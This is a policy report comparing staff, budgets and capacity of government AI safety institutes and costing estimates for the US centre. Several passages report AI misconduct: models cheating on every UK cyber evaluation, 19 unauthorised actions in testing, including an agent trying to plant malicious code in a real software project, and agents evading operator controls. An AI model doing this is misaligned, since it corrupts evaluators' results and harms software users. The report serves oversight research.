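The government had already begun to restrict information about AI testing. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director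 would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

Budd supported the NSA's involvement but wanted the centre to keep publishing where possible. He pointed to its research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses decide which systems to avoid.

The halt was not complete. The centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. The model was released on 16 June, a week after the *Wall Street Journal* report, so the centre almost certainly published the assessment after the order. The notice also uses the name CAISI, which suggests it appeared before the autumn renaming.

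The administration may have exempted Chinese models from the order. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for research on these models and for publishing evaluations of them "as appropriate". The administration could also have relaxed the order for a time and then tightened it. Either explanation would be consistent with the Associated Press's finding that publication had stopped by November.

The centre has continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for companies that train or test AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They cover what to do when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets around its operator's controls. Among other things, they advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their security, and to be able to shut agents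 down quickly. ExecutiveGov reported that the practices draw partly on the centre's experience of testing frontier models. The public therefore gets some benefit from the tests even when it cannot see a particular model's results.

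## Other governments' institutes and how to compare them

The UK institute and the US centre belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. J-AISI (2026), a presentation by Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. India and China are not members.

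In the table, "not published" means no reliable figure seems to be public, and "not checked" means the government may well have published one.

| Body | Legal form | Staff | Money | Period | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Over 140 (2026) | Not published | – | Can demand information and access to models, fine companies and order models off the market |
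| – its AI safety unit | One of the office's six units | 36 to just over 40 (2026) | Not published | – | Oversees the most advanced models under the same law |
| Japan | Secretariat inside a public technology agency | 31, some part-time (April 2026) | ¥8.8 billion | One-off, fiscal 2025 | None; advises and publishes guidance |
| UK | Part of a government department | Over 100 technical; total not published | £66 million | Yearly | None |
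| US | Centre within NIST | Not published; probably 25–40 | Up to $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | Fiscal 2026 | None |
| Australia, Canada, France, India, Singapore, South Korea, and China's nearest counterpart | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Even the rows with figures are hard to compare, because each government counts different people and different money.

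### The EU AI Office

Much of the AI Office has little to do with safety. The European Commission lists six units in the office, including one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. Others promote research and innovation, including in robotics.

In 2026 the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that its AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Press counts of the safety unit that summer were slightly lower. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gave 36 on 28 July, and ot.gr's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, gave 37 a few days later. In late September the New York Times put the number at about 40, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). The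 lower counts may leave out trainees or officials on loan from national governments, or a few people may have joined or left between counts.

The safety and compliance units together employed 71 people in August, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McAleese's guess of 50 FTEs for the AI Office is higher than the safety unit's headcount but lower than the two units' combined total.

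The choice of group decides whether the EU looks far behind the UK or level with it. Here the UK institute has 100 to 150 people:

| EU staff included | People | UK staff as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit | 36–40 | 2.5–4.2 |
| Safety and compliance units | 71 | 1.4–2.1 |
| Whole AI Office | 140 | 0.7–1.1 |

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, made the gap look even larger by claiming, in an article apparently from early 2025, that the UK had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight. He divided the UK institute's 150 or more staff by the roughly 30 people in the AI Office who worked on implementing the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. By his own count the whole office had about 85 staff, which would have made the UK institute less than twice as large. It is sensible to leave out AI Office staff who fund robotics research, but he should then have left out the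 UK institute's support staff as well.

EU staff also have to enforce the law. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and access to models, restrict or recall a model, and fine a model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Staff have to draft these requests, read the replies and decide whether a company has broken the law, and they can't spend that time testing models. The UK institute's staff have no such duties, but they have to negotiate for access that the AI Office can demand.

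The EU's powers also have gaps. Uuk notes that the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it is unclear whether the Act covered OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

Announced staff numbers are a poor guide to actual ones. In May 2024 the Commission said that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Voss's figure of 85 came more than six months later, and the Commission did not report reaching 140 until 2026. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026.

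Later hiring plans are just as easy to misread:

- Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and a plan to recruit 35 more by the end of the year.
- MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 more, partly to run a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision.
- Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people.
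- Politis reported that about 40 posts would become available in the two units during 2027.

The last two are probably the same posts, in which case most of the 38 had not started work when the law took effect. The others may also overlap, so adding them all would greatly exaggerate the office's growth. The 60 independent experts on the Commission's scientific panel are not staff either.

The Commission does not seem to have published a separate budget for the AI Office. In 2024 it planned to pay for the office by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology fund. Member states questioned the plan, according to *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024).

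### Japan's institute

Japan founded its institute in February 2024. Its secretariat is inside IPA, a public technology agency. Twelve ministries and five research and technology organisations, including IPA, take part in its work. According to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, the institute "does not issue fines or approvals".

The best source on the size of Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) is the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026), a plan to strengthen the institute. It puts the staff at 31, including people who also hold posts at IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. If ten of the 31 spent half their time on their other job, the institute would have 26 FTEs. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

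The Japanese government wants ministries to lend the institute 13 more officials for one or two years. Five would work on data quality, certification, and safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare and robotics. Three would work on AI security and national security, and three on administration. The last two would handle foreign relations and a survey of how people use AI. Few of them would test models, so the institute's headcount could grow by two-fifths with little change in its capacity for testing. A count of AI staff across the government might also include these officials twice, once at the institute and once at their home ministry.

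The institute also publishes work by people it does not employ. The National Institute of Informatics built datasets for making Japanese-language models safer, and the safety institute shared them with other countries under its own name. The safety institute hired NEC and other companies to build an automated tool for detecting harmful outputs. A count of 31 leaves out all these people, but including everyone at the partner organisations would be a much bigger mistake, since most of them work on other subjects.

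Japan's Cabinet Office found that the country's AI safety institute lacked the staff and money to build its own testing tools or run its own evaluations, and was producing only guides for companies.

The institute's funding has since grown much faster than its staff. In supplementary budgets, which are extra money that parliament approves during the year, it received ¥380 million ($2.5 million) for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) for fiscal 2025, 23 times as much. The dollar figures assume ¥150 to the dollar, roughly the rate in the plan.

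The larger sum, $59 million, would be $1.9 million for each of the 31 staff, so most of it must be for things other than pay. The plan mentions computing, test equipment and a contract with another research institute to study the safety of robots. The governing party had asked for a stable yearly grant, but in April 2026 the government was still considering it. The $59 million is therefore a poor comparison for the UK institute's yearly budget, though the two look similar in size.

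### How much larger is the UK institute than the US centre?

Transformer reported in mid-2026 that the UK institute had "more than three times" the US centre's staff. The Japanese plan offers a separate check. It puts the US centre at about 30 people, using information from 2024, and the UK institute at 200 or more as of September 2025, including 90 specialists. The answer depends heavily on which UK figure one divides by 30:

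| UK figure | People | Multiple of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, according to Japan | 90 | 3.0 |
| Technical staff, according to the institute | Over 100 | Over 3.3 |
| Total, if a third of staff are non-technical | 150 | 5.0 |
| Total, according to Japan | 200 or more | 6.7 or more |

Transformer's phrase best fits the UK institute's technical staff. If Transformer counted only those staff, it compared part of the UK institute with the whole of the US centre and understated the UK's lead. The Japanese figure of 30 also supports the estimate of 25 to 40 for the US centre, although that figure predates the centre's recent departures.

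The figure of 200 for the UK is less convincing, because it would mean that more than half of the institute's staff were not specialists. Japanese officials may have taken it from a British minister's 2024 total, which also covered the AI Policy Directorate. In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to aim for 200 people to match the UK. If the figure includes the directorate, Japan is trying to match an institute plus a policy department. The April plan has lower targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028.

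Transformer's funding ratio (almost six to one) and the Associated Press's (about eight to one) differ mostly because they use different US figures. At the October 2026 exchange rate, the UK institute's £66 million was worth about $89 million. The table also shows the result for £60 million, the likely yearly average of its Spending Review settlement.

| US figure | UK at £60 million ($81 million) | UK at £66 million ($89 million) |
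|---|---|---|
| $15 million, with the loan | 5.4 times | 5.9 times |
| $10 million, without the loan | 8.1 times | 8.9 times |
| $27 million, requested for fiscal 2027 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |

Transformer's "almost six times" matches the ratio of £66 million to $15 million. The Associated Press's "one-eighth" fits a UK budget of £60 million better than one of £66 million, which would make the US budget about one-ninth of the UK's. So the two outlets may have used different UK figures as well as different US ones.

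Both articles used a US figure that was reasonable at the time, because the last year covered by the loan ended between their publication dates. For late 2026, a ratio of about nine is better.

The ratio of UK to US funding could soon rise or fall. If the UK spreads the extra £120 million from its October Budget over three years, its institute will have about £106 million ($143 million) a year. That would be 14 times the US centre's $10 million, but about five times the $27 million the administration requested.

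Exchange rates work fairly well for comparing the UK and US institutes' budgets, though they can mislead when pay differs between countries. The UK institute's top salary of £145,000 converts to about $196,000, close to the $195,200 that IFP assumes for technical staff at the US centre. Most UK pay bands are lower, however, so the UK institute can probably hire somewhat more people for the same money.

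### Share of government spending

IFP does not show how it calculated that the US would need to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that the UK devotes to its institute. If the UK institute costs $89 million, that figure is right only if the US government's budget is nearly ten times the UK's.

That multiple looks too high. US federal spending is roughly $7 trillion a year, and UK public spending is about £1.3 trillion ($1.75 trillion). The US budget is about four times as large, so matching the UK's share would cost around $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of UK spending, such as one that leaves out pensions and other benefits.

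Even $350 million is 35 times the centre's appropriation, so the comparison shows that the UK gives its institute a much higher priority. It can't be used to work out how much the US needs to spend, because a test costs about the same whichever government runs it. By the same measure, a small country with ten testers could appear more serious about AI safety than the US or the UK.

The measure also covers only one body in each country. It leaves out the work on AI and cyberattacks that President Trump assigned to the NSA and other agencies, as well as the new AI security unit planned in Britain.

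### How many people work at government institutes?

Only four of the bodies in the table have usable staff figures:

| Body | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | 100 | 200 |
| EU AI Office | 36 | 140 |
| US centre | 25 | 40 |
| Japan's institute | 31 | 31 |
| Total | 192 | 411 |

The low total includes only technical staff for the UK and only the AI Office's safety unit for the EU. The high total includes the whole AI Office and uses Japan's figure for the UK. Both totals are headcounts, so the number of full-time equivalents is lower.

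The range of roughly 190 to 410 people excludes Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. If each of these eight had 10 to 31 people (Japan has 31), they would add about 80 to 250, bringing the worldwide total to between 270 and 660. This is a guess to show the scale and isn't based on their records.

The range also leaves out experts on loan from other agencies and researchers whom the institutes pay through grants or contracts. These omissions may be larger in some countries than in others. The Japanese Cabinet Office describes the UK and US as building their own testing teams, but Canada, Singapore and South Korea as relying on open-source tools and outside researchers. In July 2025 the UK and Canadian institutes announced a research fund worth about ¥3 billion, or $20 million. Adding the two institutes' budgets together could count some of this money twice,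 and their staff counts would leave out the outside researchers it supports.

Adding these totals to McAleese's 1,100 would count some staff twice, because he already includes 135 FTEs at the UK institute, the EU AI Office and the US centre. The equivalent headcount for those three is 161 to 380. Using that range instead of his 135 would raise his total by 26 to 245, though the upper figure would include many EU officials who do no safety work.

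## Estimating the staff an institute needs from its tasks

The few hundred people at government institutes could be enough or far too few, depending on what governments want them to do. One can work out how many staff an institute needs, and what they would cost, by listing its tasks and estimating how many people each would take.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in a May 2026 report that the US centre needs $84 million a year. IFP describes itself as non-partisan and focused on innovation policy (IFP, 2025). Arthur Tellis, who co-wrote the report, used to work in the Pentagon's cost-assessment office, according to his staff profile (IFP, *Arthur Tellis*).

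IFP is also an advocate, and in 2025 it was already urging the White House to build the government's capacity to evaluate AI models. In its costing, IFP asks Congress to increase the centre's appropriation and to create a non-profit foundation that could raise outside money for NIST. It also asks the administration to move money to the centre from elsewhere in NIST and to request about $84 million for fiscal 2028. The executive summary says the centre needs "at least" $84 million, but a heading in the appendix says "up to $84M". The appendix is probably more accurate, because IFP's published assumptions give a slightly lower total.

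### What $26 million and $84 million would buy

IFP took its list of tasks from the administration's AI Action Plan and from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement about the centre. The plan only makes recommendations, so the centre has no legal duty to do everything on the list. IFP costed two versions of the centre, which it called "limited" and "equipped":

| Area | Limited, $26 million a year | Equipped, $84 million a year |
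|---|---|---|
| Testing | Core tests of new American and foreign models for weapons, cyber, propaganda and backdoor risks | A much wider set of tests, run more often |
| Research | No joint work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and no hackathons | A small team for both |
| Foreign AI | Basic research, with little influence on what intelligence agencies collect | Detailed analysis and regular work with those agencies |
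| Standards | Baseline standards and a small team at international bodies | A leading role internationally, and standards for responding to AI incidents |
| Industry | Occasional meetings and a point of contact for joint research | Help with protecting AI companies' secrets and with a new centre for sharing reports of AI-enabled attacks |

The two budgets differ by $58 million because they cover different amounts of work. Nobody can say how many people the centre needs until someone decides which of these tasks it should do. Several of the tasks, such as protecting American companies' technology from theft, have little to do with safety.

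The limited version costs about as much as the administration requested for fiscal 2027. IFP breaks that $27 million request into an $11 million base and a $16 million increase, so the $1 million difference between its figure and NIST's is in the increase.

### From dollars to people

IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 for everyone. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, a ratio it took from NIST's 2025 budget documents, which gives about $350,000 per person. Its full breakdown is in a linked spreadsheet, but dividing the published costs by $350,000 gives approximate staff numbers:

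| Workstream | Annual cost | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

(The rows add up to 148 because of rounding.)

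That leaves $32 million. IFP adds support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff, and then 10% for other overheads. On top of that subtotal it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With *S* as the cost of support staff in millions of dollars, the total is

(52 + *S*) × 1.10 × 1.18.

One support worker for every ten technical staff would make *S* about 5.2 and the total $74 million. One for every six would make *S* about 8.7 and the total $79 million. Neither reaches $84 million. Getting there takes about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams:

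| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Four workstreams (149 FTEs) | $52.0 million |
| Support staff (about 36 FTEs) | $12.7 million |
| Other overheads | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $5.7 million |
| Total | $84.0 million |

IFP may have applied its ratio separately to several kinds of support staff, such as operations and briefing teams, which would explain the higher number. Either way, the equipped centre would have roughly 165 to 185 people. IFP may also have counted some of the $6.5 million for overheads twice, since the multiplier of 1.8 already covers many of NIST's running costs.

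The same formula gives a rough idea of what other budgets would buy:

| Annual budget | Total staff, including support |
|---|---|
| $10 million (the appropriation alone) | 22 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 |
| $26 million (limited) | 57 |
| $84 million (equipped) | 185 |

The result for $15 million fits the estimate of 25 to 40 people now at the centre. The result for $10 million is more worrying because, if IFP's costs are about right, the centre can't keep its current staff on the appropriation alone without cutting its spending on computing and contracts.

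### Two other estimates

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, proposed $59.2 million a year for the same centre. They listed 100 staff by role:

- 35 specialists: ten each on cyber, biology and Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and five on other international threats;
- 20 general evaluators and AI scientists;
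- 10 information security specialists;
- 10 people to liaise with companies, other agencies and other countries;
- 10 people in operations and legal work;
- 5 leaders;
- 10 others.

Every group's size is a multiple of five and the total is exactly 100, so they may well have picked the total first and then divided it. They don't explain why the centre needs ten biologists rather than six or 20.

Egan and colleagues' cost per person, $342,000, is almost the same as IFP's. IFP used the top salary on the government's general pay scale, and Egan and colleagues used $190,000, just below it. Both multiplied the salary by 1.8, though Egan and colleagues got their multiplier by adding 30% for benefits and 50% for overheads. Their $5 million for computing is also close to IFP's. The biggest differences are in staff numbers, where IFP's total is up to 85 higher, and in outside spending. Egan and colleagues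 set aside $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, nearly three times IFP's sum for contracts and grants. Some of the people missing from their staff list would presumably work for contractors instead.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed 80 to 150 technical staff for its enlarged centre. The centre would cost $67–155 million a year, or about $840,000 to $1 million per technical staff member, compared with $560,000 for each of the 149 people in IFP's workstreams. The federation's centre would run its own high-security computing facility and give emergency warnings to the president, so its larger mission probably explains much of the gap.

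All three estimates are at least twice the centre's present staff. But they all come from organisations that want a larger centre, and two of those organisations were proposing new tasks for it as well as estimating the staff needed for existing ones.

### Pay, peers and upkeep

IFP acknowledges in a footnote that a single salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. These errors partly cancel. Suppose the 36 support staff earned $120,000 each and 30 senior researchers earned $250,000, roughly the top of federal pay scales according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. The first change would save about $4.9 million and the second would cost about $3 million, so the total would change little. A bigger risk is that the centre couldn't fill the senior posts at that salary, since AI companies pay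 far more. Unfilled posts would lower its costs but leave work undone.

IFP's staff estimates also depend on existing institutes more than the method suggests. IFP spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with staffing at bodies such as the UK institute. If the UK institute is too small for its job, an estimate that treats its staffing as normal will also be too low. The people IFP interviewed know how long the work takes, but they also have reasons to think that evaluation deserves more money.

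IFP's ratio for support staff came partly from METR, which doesn't have to follow federal hiring and purchasing rules, so a government centre may need more administrators. The Federation of American Scientists put support at 15–20% of staff, or one support worker for every four to six others, which is close to what IFP's total implies.

IFP's least convincing assumption is that most tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, so the centre could later move the people who built them to other work. This seems unlikely for cyber tests. The UK institute had two simulated networks built for models to attack, and *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used them to compare seven models released up to February 2026. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released that April, became the first model to complete both attacks.

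In February 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. That length is now about 14 hours of expert work. At that rate it would grow 34-fold in two years, and a test would then need tasks that take an expert about 12 working weeks to still be hard. The institute doesn't treat the trend as a forecast, but even much slower progress would make a set of tests too easy within a few years.

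Old tests still have some use. The UK institute found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a test that the newest closed models can pass can still help to track open ones. Tests for propaganda may also last longer, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily produce less of it. But in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so staff have to keep checking that a pass is genuine.

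If tests quickly stop being useful, the centre would still cost $84 million in its first year. But the 70 people developing evaluations and standards would have to continue that work, so the centre would need to hire others for the new tasks that IFP expects those 70 to take over.

### Is 8% enough for computing?

AI models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are often shorter than a word. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each attempt, because tokens cost money. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), an MLex report from 3 July, describes a briefing in which the UK institute warned that low limits can make models look much less capable than they are.

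AISI's briefing *More compute, more capability* measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human time, at which it has an 80% chance of success. On cyber tasks, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14. For one recent model, it rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. In one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

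Low token limits can also hide how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens.

Even 50 million tokens may be too few. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the briefing, draws on tests of ten models on 71 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. The models learned whether each answer was correct and could try again, which makes these tests somewhat easier than an attack without such feedback.

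Some tests don't need large token budgets. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of difficult medical conversations, scores rose by only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, raising the limit from 16 million tokens to 30 million added 0.3 percentage points. An institute could save a lot of money by finding out on which tests extra tokens raise scores.

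The cyber tests themselves cost little to run. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that, at a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost about $3,600 per model on average, and about $21,000 if every attempt cost $60. IFP's $5.7 million for computing would easily cover that.

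Longer tasks are another matter. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a person, and that a week's work takes billions. If tokens cost the same as in the March tests, an attempt that used a billion would cost up to about $1,200:

| Tokens used per attempt | 355 attempts, at most | Models that $5.7 million would cover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $21,000 | About 270 |
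| 1 billion | $426,000 | 13 |

Testing thirteen models a year on one set of cyber tests is not much for a centre that is supposed to follow American and foreign models across several kinds of risk. The limited version of the centre would have about $1.8 million for computing, enough to test four models a year. Prices per token may fall, but models' time horizons are also growing, so the 8% could be enough in 2026 and too little a year or two later.

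It also wouldn't pay for secure hosting. Some tests need direct access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), which a foreign government might try to steal. The Federation of American Scientists suggested that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for this work, but they would have to be in a facility that could withstand attacks by other states. Setting up the federation's enlarged centre, including that facility, would cost at least $155 million, far more than IFP's annual budget. The equipped centre would probably have to borrow secure computers from the Department of Energy, a short-term step the federation also recommends.

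## What headcount leaves out of capacity

Every staffing estimate for the US centre is based on an assumption about how much work a given number of people will complete. That amount depends on their experience, what AI companies let them test, and how much they can hand over to AI systems. A headcount doesn't measure any of these factors, but there are still good reasons to start with one.

### The case for headcount

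An institute with very few staff can't cover several risks at once. When The New York Times visited the UK institute in May 2026, four experts were working on tricking one chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. The institute also studies cyberattacks, manipulation, and whether models notice they are being tested. If each of these four subjects needed a team of four, testing one model would take 16 people, and testing two models released in the same week would take 32. The US centre probably has 25 to 40 staff, including managers and administrators, so it would have to test the models one after the other or skip some subjects.

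A delay of a few weeks can make a test much less useful. The UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model, and security experts widely cited the findings.

People are also usually the largest cost. In IFP's $84 million budget for the US centre, about $65 million goes to staff and their running costs, and less than $6 million to computing. Staff may account for a smaller share in the UK, where paying 150 people the top salary and pension would take less than 40% of the institute's budget.

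Finally, outsiders can roughly check staff numbers from team pages, job adverts and LinkedIn, but they often can't check the work itself. The UK institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so a count of its publications would miss part of what its staff produce.

### Are a few thousand people enough?

McAleese has used headcounts from past projects to suggest how many people AI safety needs. When a commenter compared his 1,100 FTEs with the number of green jobs, he replied with four technical projects that he considered more similar:

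| Project | People, according to McAleese |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (2020) | About 2,000 researchers, plus 3,000 FTEs in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project (1990–2003) | About 3,000 researchers at some 20 centres |
| ITER fusion experiment (since 2006) | About 2,000 engineers and scientists; 5,000 FTEs in total |
| CERN and the Large Hadron Collider (since 1994) | About 3,000 researchers on site; 15,000 collaborators worldwide |

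He concluded that a few thousand talented, focused people can make progress on a major technical problem, and in another discussion he suggested that a few thousand FTEs might be the minimum. The field would have to triple to reach 3,300, which would take just under four years if it kept growing by a third a year.

A commenter accepted that a few thousand people might be enough, but thought that providing too few resources would be much worse than providing too many. The commenter also thought the field could use its existing resources much faster. If the danger is as serious as people in the field believe, the commenter is right that too few would be worse than too many. But that doesn't determine how many people the field needs, because it supports a target of 50,000 as easily as one of 5,000.

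McAleese's comparison is weak evidence for any particular number. He got the figures from ChatGPT with web search, and they mix researchers, FTEs and outside collaborators. He also chose the projects himself, after pointing out that possible comparisons run from one person (Newton, working on gravity) to about 400,000 (the Apollo programme). His list includes ITER, which is still under construction, but no projects on which a few thousand people worked for years and failed, so it can't show how often that many people are enough.

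The projects also had clearer goals. Geneticists knew what a finished genome sequence would look like, but AI safety researchers disagree about what would count as solving alignment and even about which work contributes to it.

### Too few people to supervise the rest

Hiring more people does little good if nobody has time to guide them. Hiring managers, research leads and funders interviewed in late 2025 said that each senior researcher could mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of the work fell, even where an organisation had money to hire more. The spring 2026 review of hiring also found that fellowships supplied many juniors, but senior researchers were scarce and research managers were particularly hard to find.

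Suppose that a senior researcher can properly supervise four juniors. Two teams of 30 could then have very different capacity:

| | Senior researchers | Junior researchers | Juniors with proper supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| Team B | 2 | 28 | 8 |

Adding ten juniors to team B would increase its headcount by a third without increasing the number of people who get proper supervision. Hiring one more senior researcher would give four more people proper supervision.

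Support staff can make a similar difference. The spring review argues that a good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says that people neglect management and operations because these jobs seem less exciting than working on the problem directly. A count of researchers alone wouldn't change when an organisation filled such a post.

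The evidence for this shortage is mostly anecdotal. The interviews covered 23 people, and the review relied heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot about hiring. Neither counted the field's senior researchers. But according to the interviews, some larger organisations could have supervised more people and were kept from hiring them only by internal limits on headcount, so headcount was the right measure for those organisations.

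### Uneven output

Researchers also differ greatly in how much they publish. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as a power of *n*. In the classic version of his law, this number is proportional to 1/*n*², so for every 100 authors with one paper, 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

Later studies have found similar patterns:

- *Coauthorship and citation in scientific publishing* (2013) found that the most productive 20% of authors produced about 80% of the output. Output was still very uneven after an adjustment for large collaborations.
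- *Top performers and top journals* (2026) found that in the most concentrated disciplines, the top 10% of authors often produced more than half of the output. It gave more weight to papers in prestigious journals, where those authors publish a larger share of the articles.
- *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades* (2024), a study of Polish scientists, cites earlier evidence that individual performance follows a power law instead of a normal curve. The average then says little about a typical researcher.

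If 20% of people produce 80% of the output, each of them produces 16 times as much as each of the others. In a team of 30, six people would produce 80% of the output. Losing three of those six would cut output by 40%, while losing three of the other 24 would cut it by only 2.5%, though headcount would fall by 10% either way. Reports that the US centre has "experienced departures" are therefore weak evidence of how much capacity it has lost.

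Publication figures probably exaggerate how much productivity varies among an institute's staff. The figures include students who wrote one paper and then left research, whereas an institute's staff are all still doing the job. Senior scientists also put their names on papers for which juniors did much of the work, so firing the less productive 80% would not leave 80% of the output. Much of an institute's work, such as reading transcripts to check whether a model cheated, never appears in a journal.

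Uneven output can be a reason to hire more people. If one recruit in ten, on average, turns out to be exceptional and nobody can predict which, a team of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one, and a team of 30 has a 96% chance.

### Access and authority

The UK institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The New York Times. They can attack a finished model, but without that information even a larger team couldn't look at its training for the cause of a problem.

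An institute can also lose access to models while its staff numbers stay the same. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos. By September, Anthropic had declined to let it test a successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, compared this with the previous year, when Anthropic said it had given government researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development. Their tests led Anthropic to change its defences. If the institute gets access to Mythos 5.1 later, it may still find faults, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

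It is unclear why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Only selected American organisations can use the model, but the same was true of Mythos 5, which the institute tested. In those tests, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations and tightening containment and monitoring, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has said whether the episode was also the reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

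Even good access does not give an institute influence over decisions. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who weighed in on the White House's first response to Mythos, and none of them worked for the US centre. In Transformer's view, the UK institute has more influence within its government. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. One of its interim directors had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister.

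### Who gets credit in system cards

A system card is a company's description of a new model's abilities and the tests it went through. Transformer compared the 2026 cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies' cards listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre.

That could mean the UK institute is better at finding them, as expected with more than three times the staff. But other documents show the US centre doing similar work. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on the US centre's biological and cyber evaluations and on the UK institute's cyber evaluations. Anthropic says the US centre tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company has an obvious interest in reporting that verdict, but the statement shows that the centre had access.

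The US centre and UK AISI also work together, which makes it hard to credit results to either one alone. NIST says the US centre's research and evaluations, done in partnership with UK AISI, led OpenAI and Anthropic to make specific security improvements. UK AISI also says both bodies took part in the work with the two companies.

The system cards Transformer compared are good evidence that the UK institute found problems, but only weak evidence that the US centre found none. Companies decide what goes into a card, and governments decide what their testers may disclose. In June, the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments, and it may have preferred to keep other findings out of the cards too.

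### AI systems as researchers

The same number of people can also do more work if AI systems take over part of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct bad behaviour in other models. They chose ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
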